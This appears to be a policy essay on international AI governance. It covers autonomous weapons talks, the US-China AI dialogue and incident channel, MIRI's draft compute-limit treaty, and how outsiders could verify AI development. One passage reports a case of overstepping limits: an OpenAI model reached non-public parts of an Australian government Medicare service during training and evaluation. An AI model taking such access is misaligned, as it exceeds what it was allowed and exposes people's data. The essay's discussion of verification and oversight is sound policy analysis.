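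A ban on autonomous weapons is also much harder to define than a ban on anti-personnel mines. A mine is an object, and in 1997 the main argument about its definition concerned the word "primarily". Autonomy is a capability that a software update can add to a drone without changing how it looks. Since the 1980s, some navies have had ship-mounted guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and they do not want to lose them. Most treaty supporters therefore want to ban some systems and regulate others, which is harder to explain than a total ban. Thöni expects the next two years of talks to decide which weapons belong in which category.

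A narrow definition would also leave out much of what worries people. AI can recommend hundreds of targets for a human officer to approve, perhaps after a few seconds' thought. The Guardian reports that Israel and the United States have used AI-enabled targeting in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. If a person approves each target, the weapon is not autonomous under the UN description, and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply. The name Stop Killer Robots, chosen in 2013, describes only part of the problem, though the coalition has started to mention "AI in the targeting cycle".

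None of these differences makes a treaty impossible. Bomblets were also militarily useful and hard to define, but a core group still negotiated a ban on most of them without the main opponents.

### Leaving the CCW

States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. A government could invite willing states to separate talks, as Canada did for mines and Norway did for cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did in 2016 for the nuclear weapons ban. The October resolution asked the CCW to act, so it was not a vote for General Assembly negotiations.

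NGOs are already calling for negotiations outside the current forum. Shortly before the conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the 1997 and 2008 treaties. Løvold concluded afterwards that serious states would have to go "elsewhere". Associated Press, Reuters and AFP reports on the conference mention no government offering to host such a process, though one could have been discussing it privately.

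Several governments could host treaty negotiations. Costa Rica held a regional conference on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Austria brought together more than 140 states in Vienna in April 2024, though both meetings were for discussion, not negotiation. The people and governments needed for a core group also exist. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, all in the group of seven, helped steer the cluster munition talks. So did Peru, whose ambassador wrote the October mandate, and Norway, which had called for a strong one.

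Governments may be staying in the talks because a protocol accepted by Russia, China and the United States would be worth more than one without them. Leaving is also easier once talks have finished. The landmine talks had ended by May 1996 with a text that campaigners could reject. The GGE, however, now has work until 2028, so any government reluctant to leave can say that it is waiting for the outcome. Løvold told Reuters that the draft deal seemed "designed to keep talks trapped" in the consensus process. That motive would be hard to prove, but the mandate may well have that effect.

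### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a separate treaty expect it to affect states that never join. It would give governments a common definition and a reason to refuse exports or joint operations involving the banned weapons. Manufacturers could lose customers. The treaty could also make the United States or Russia more willing to discuss some rules in the CCW, if only to avoid leaving the subject to others. The Oslo process seems to have had this effect with cluster munitions.

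Sceptics can answer that the treaty, like the nuclear ban, would bind states that had little intention of building these weapons. Stigma may have restrained the United States on mines, but it would probably do less here because American forces have more use for autonomous drones. A ban would also be hard to verify, because inspectors would need to examine software that every army keeps secret. Parties that felt threatened could leave the treaty, or secretly restore the banned function in a few weeks.

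The sceptics are probably right about the first years of such a treaty if only the states most eager for it joined. They could be wrong if France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine joined too. These four make or use large numbers of drones, so a ban would restrict what they do, and the first three could raise it with the United States inside NATO. But they have more to lose than Austria or Costa Rica, and would probably ask for exemptions, as some of them did in the cluster munition talks. A core group would then have to decide how far it was willing to weaken the text to include them.

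## What would participation change in an agreement on frontier AI safety?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two days before the CCW conference in Geneva ended. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva resisted committing to negotiate binding rules on a closely related subject. The US government prefers to discuss AI risks privately with China. AI safety groups have written a complete treaty without any government's involvement.

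### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet. The Chinese foreign ministry published its own version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

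| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the term doesn't appear in the Chinese text.

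Neither text requires anyone to change how they develop AI, and both leave the channel almost undefined. Stan notes that the White House does not explain what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that it is also unknown who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

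A recent case shows why the definition matters. In June 2026, during training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the incident is serious enough for an alert. If it is, the alert would go through the channel to China but not to Australia.

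An alert also depends on a developer noticing the incident and telling its own government, which then has to decide whether to tell its main rival. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, see the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap. They also recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, because such a channel requires both sides to recognise a shared vulnerability but not to trust each other first.

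The November round produced little that outsiders can check. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His account after the summit was mostly about military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but then spoke only of major military operations, which could leave out a drone strike on a single vehicle.

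Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure human control of AI, but it does not report that they agreed to do so. It is also unclear whether the Dialogue held a separate session. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date, and a week later Gilad Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next exchange was due that month. Neither side seems to have published a result by early December. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

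Abiri also argues that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would be a real restriction, and AI safety groups have been proposing restrictions for some time.

### A treaty that nobody has been asked to sign

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that believes superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published it in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would check compliance.

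The central article would bar anyone from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Developers would have to declare training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance and let the technical body monitor them.

Other articles would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, to be in a declared facility. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how declared chips were being used.

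The threshold can be as small as 16 chips because that many would take years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years. A 100-megawatt data centre could run roughly 70,000 of them, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling, and would pass the limit in about ten hours.

Limits on chips would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It provides for challenge inspections and protects whistleblowers. Parties could respond to a dangerous violation with measures ranging from trade restrictions to disabling the hardware. A party could withdraw with a year's notice, but would have to help show that it could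 not build prohibited systems after leaving.

MIRI's draft treaty is far more ambitious than anything the two governments have discussed, and MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist. When the landmine campaigners wrote a complete treaty, Austria was already circulating a similar one, but no government is circulating one like MIRI's.

Two other appeals make less detailed demands and have more supporters. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which three research and policy organisations launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it at the launch. It gave examples of possible limits but left the choice to governments, which made it easier to sign. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments are not close to such an agreement. In the second appeal,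 in September 2026, more than 60 organisations and experts called for a moratorium.

Britain's plan is less ambitious but has government backing. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to reach agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

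Independent checks are the most likely way for civil society to get a role in the Compact, though government institutes or commercial auditors could carry them out instead. NGOs can also send recommendations to a G20 presidency through the Civil 20 forum, but they do not attend the negotiations where governments agree on the text. The G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has asked it not to govern AI. So the Compact will probably be voluntary, or very mild, unless the United States changes its position.

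### Two governments to persuade

A frontier AI treaty depends on very few states. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. If that is roughly right, a treaty among all other countries would cover about a tenth of the activity. On the crude scale used earlier for ten imaginary states, a text with a strictness of 60 and coverage of a tenth scores 6, while a text with a strictness of 10 scores 10 if every state joins.

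The routes that worked for landmines and cluster munitions are therefore much less useful here. Willing states could write a strict treaty without the two largest AI powers, but most of the development they worry about would continue. Some willing states do have leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips. But if the Dutch or Taiwanese government used this leverage to restrain American developers, it would be confronting the country it most depends on for defence.

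Campaigners can operate freely in the United States, which is currently more openly reluctant than China to accept global rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Trump repeated his opposition to global rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

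China sounds more willing. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, has proposed discussing "globally applicable rules and standards" with the Americans, as reported in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But this position is easy to hold while Washington refuses. Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, and a limit on training would do that unless it applied to both countries and lasted. Independent groups can't campaign in China to test how serious the government is, but scientists have more access. Chinese and Western researchers have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in Beijing in March 2024 they jointly proposed red lines of their own.

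The events of September 2026 are the best evidence so far of what pressure can do. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over its race to build superintelligence, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Tesla all called for stricter regulation of frontier development. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state media accused Anthropic's chief executive of fearmongering to help America. Within weeks, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced the Dialogue.

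Trump and Xi had already discussed an official dialogue in May, so it is hard to credit public pressure for it, though the public alarm may have made them more eager to have something to announce. The alarm did not lead them to restrict anything, and Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

A seat for NGOs in the Dialogue would probably not have changed that, because two governments that have not agreed to negotiate a limit would not start at an observer's request. Campaigners are more likely to make the US position more ambitious by influencing the government before it settles that position, as they did in Canada before the landmine talks. The administration sees limits as an advantage for China, so campaigners would have to persuade it that China would accept them too. Chinese scientists could help make this argument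 more than American campaigners can.

### What outsiders can see

Landmine Monitor and the 1986 seismic project worked because violations left traces that outsiders could detect. AI development leaves some similar traces. A large data centre needs buildings, cooling equipment and a power supply, all of which are hard to hide. Researchers can estimate its capacity from satellite images, planning documents and grid connections.

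The research group Epoch AI does this. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), it estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI needed no one's permission to make this comparison, which would be useful to a government worried about a secret Chinese lead. But estimating a data centre's computing power doesn't show how that power is used. The same chips can train a new model or answer users' questions, and both need electricity. In the example above, the forbidden run takes ten hours in a building that looks the same from space for years.

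Outsiders can also track chips, though less reliably. Company accounts and customs records show roughly how many a manufacturer sells, but they omit smuggled chips, and a customer can rent computing power in another country. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, so only inspections or reliable records could enforce MIRI's lower threshold.

Anyone with enough hardware can test a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Several leading Chinese companies release weights, so in this respect outsiders can study China's best models more closely than America's. But testing a released model won't show whether the company has kept a stronger one private.

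Estimates of training compute are weaker still. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can't confirm this either, and Anthropic is one of the companies that a treaty would restrict. But if Kaplan is right, independent monitors have been erring in the same direction, so averaging their estimates would not correct the error.

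Kaplan's statement also raises a problem for any treaty that sets a fixed cap on computation. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After about two and a half years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 10²⁶ achieve now. A cap could then restrain very little, even if everyone obeyed it. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but satellites can't detect an improved algorithm.

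For this, monitors need access inside the companies, because satellite images can't show how fast AI models are improving or why. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

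However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This is a fair concern, since publishing a better training method would work against the purpose of a safety agreement. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it. A country that covers equipment during a chemical weapons inspection must try to satisfy the inspectors in another way, but Anthropic had no such obligation and could have refused METR access.

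| What monitors want to know | Evidence outsiders can get | What they need from a company or government |
|---|---|---|
| Where large clusters are | Satellite images, permits, power supply | Sites that are small or hidden |
| How many chips a country has | Sales and trade records | Serial numbers and locations |
| What a released model can do | Tests of the model | Versions without safeguards |
| How much training a model took | Rough estimates | Training records |
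| Whether AI is speeding up AI research | Little beyond public statements | Internal data and staff interviews |

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. An employee may know that a company trained a model without declaring it, the kind of violation outsiders are least able to detect. But one person's account can be mistaken or malicious, so someone would need the authority to investigate it. Whistleblowing would also work less evenly across countries than satellite monitoring. An engineer in Hangzhou would take a much greater risk by resigning and talking to journalists than one in California would. American negotiators could reasonably object that a treaty relying on whistleblowers would expose violations by American companies more often than violations by Chinese ones.

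Civil society can therefore already do part of the verification, and governments could use that work even if they negotiated in private. But it can't replace inspections for verifying a limit on training. The argument for giving outsiders a formal role is strongest where they can't gather enough evidence themselves. If a monitoring group found an undeclared data centre, for example, it would need a body that had to respond and could send inspectors inside.

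### Who would defend the agreement

The current arrangement is easy to abandon. The Dialogue rests on two leaders' statements, which no legislature has approved. It is also tied to the two countries' trade relationship, which could break down. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military channels with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It could likewise suspend AI talks over something unrelated to AI.

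A treaty would be harder to abandon but also harder to secure, because the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. Campaigners could help win that vote, as they did for the test ban in 1963. They could also defend the treaty later by explaining to legislators what withdrawal would mean. The recent exits from the landmine treaty suggest that such lobbying isn't enough once a government thinks a rival is gaining an advantage.

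Members of an AI agreement would probably have to give up more the longer they stayed in, whereas most members of a landmine ban give up about the same every year. A limit on AI development would mean forgoing medicines, profits or military advantages whose value might keep rising, and a party that left could exceed the limit within hours if its chips were still running. That would give each side a reason to leave first. MIRI's year of notice and its rule about dismantling capacity are meant to deal with this, but the other parties would have to enforce them against a superpower that was leaving.

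Companies might be stronger defenders of an agreement than NGOs. A developer that has accepted a limit has a commercial interest in its competitors obeying it too, and can pay lobbyists for years. But it would want the limit removed if it thought it could win without one. In China, the defenders would have to be inside the state, such as officials responsible for the agreement or scientists who advise them. NGO participation in the drafting would therefore create defenders in only one of the two countries that matter most.

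### How independent are AI organisations?

Civil society is much harder to separate from companies in AI than it was for landmines. Former staff of mine manufacturers did not run Landmine Monitor, but METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants strict limits on AI, also led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed the call for red lines.

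These links do not make the organisations' findings wrong. Barnes's experience helps METR assess a developer's research, and METR has criticised Anthropic. METR also says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their models. Because a company can withdraw that access at any time, METR still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Funding can also damage a group's credibility without changing its results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by Epoch AI, and had access to much of it. Epoch did not tell all the contributing mathematicians about this, and later said it should have been more open. The episode is no particular reason to doubt Epoch's data centre estimates, but a government that disliked them could use it to dismiss them.

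MIRI has fewer ties to the developers, but it has long argued that they should stop development. If it reported that a company had broken a limit, the company would point out that MIRI had wanted to shut it down for years. The ICBL, which both campaigns and monitors, has had the same difficulty.

Instead of sorting organisations into civil society and industry, it would help to ask who pays each one, whether it can publish without a developer's consent, and whether its funders would gain or lose from the proposed rule. METR has fairly independent funding but less freedom to publish. Negotiators could give such a group access as a technical expert without treating it as a representative of the public, which METR has never claimed to be.

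Companies have other ways to influence an agreement. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had committed more than $100 million to a political network opposed to strict AI regulation. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Few NGOs can spend this much. Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended the Trump-Xi summits in May and September 2026, according to The Straits Times. His attendance doesn't show that he influenced the outcome, but no safety group had comparable access.

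Closed talks would exclude NGOs more completely than companies. A government can't assess a training limit without asking developers what it would mean, so it will consult companies formally or informally. Open talks would not remove this advantage, as the hundreds of lobbyists at the plastics negotiations show, but they would let outsiders hear and dispute some of what the companies were asking for.

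### Open, closed or staged

Supporters of open negotiations can argue that very few people would write a frontier AI agreement that would affect everyone. Openness would also let independent researchers find mistakes, such as a threshold that better algorithms would soon make useless, while governments could still correct them. But the United States and China can refuse to negotiate this way, and even a very good agreement would achieve little without them.

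Closed talks arguably suit a bargain between two governments that would have to discuss military systems. As the theories of secrecy predict, Trump might find it easier to accept a limit in private than in front of people who would accuse him of surrendering to China. But the two governments might also agree on very little and call it a success. The public account of the Shenzhen meeting is too vague for outsiders to tell whether this has already happened.

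Staged participation is meant to combine the two by opening some parts of a negotiation and closing others. It could work as follows for an agreement that started between the United States and China.

| Stage | Who would take part | Why | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subjects | Anyone, through hearings and written proposals | Governments hear about problems before they settle their positions | They can listen politely and change nothing |
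| Trial offers | The two governments only | Each can test a limit without a public fight | Most of the ambition is decided here |
| Technical rules | Governments, with independent and company experts | Officials don't know enough about training or chips | Developers have the most expertise and an interest in loose rules |
| Draft text | Governments, but with drafts open for comment | Outsiders can find loopholes in time | Opponents can attack a compromise before it is finished |
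| Ratification | Legislatures, with public debate | Support at home makes an exit harder | The text can no longer change |
| Monitoring | Inspectors, with a right for outsiders to submit evidence | NGOs can find undeclared sites | A state may treat their work as spying |

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a discouraging example of opening only some stages of a negotiation to civil society, since preparation was open but drafting was closed. A government that dislikes scrutiny can invite everyone to the stages where little is at stake and exclude them from the others.

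One possible safeguard is to publish each draft with the disputed options and the governments supporting each one. NGOs would then know which government to pressure. Publication would remove some of the privacy that lets governments make trial offers, so it makes sense only after they have agreed on the main bargain. With only two governments, even a draft without names would leave little doubt about which one supported each option.

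In the near future, outsiders are most likely to have influence when the technical rules are written. The incident channel still needs a definition of an incident and a procedure for responding to one, and neither requires Trump or Xi to accept a limit on development. Sun suggests that the two countries agree on contact points, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Independent researchers from both countries could draft these and test them on past cases, much as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, also thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

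Governments would give up fairly little by granting outsiders a right to submit evidence at the monitoring stage, because outsiders will watch data centres whether or not a treaty mentions them. The right would be much more useful if the treaty also gave the inspectors a deadline to answer each credible report, because a government could otherwise accept the evidence and leave it unread.
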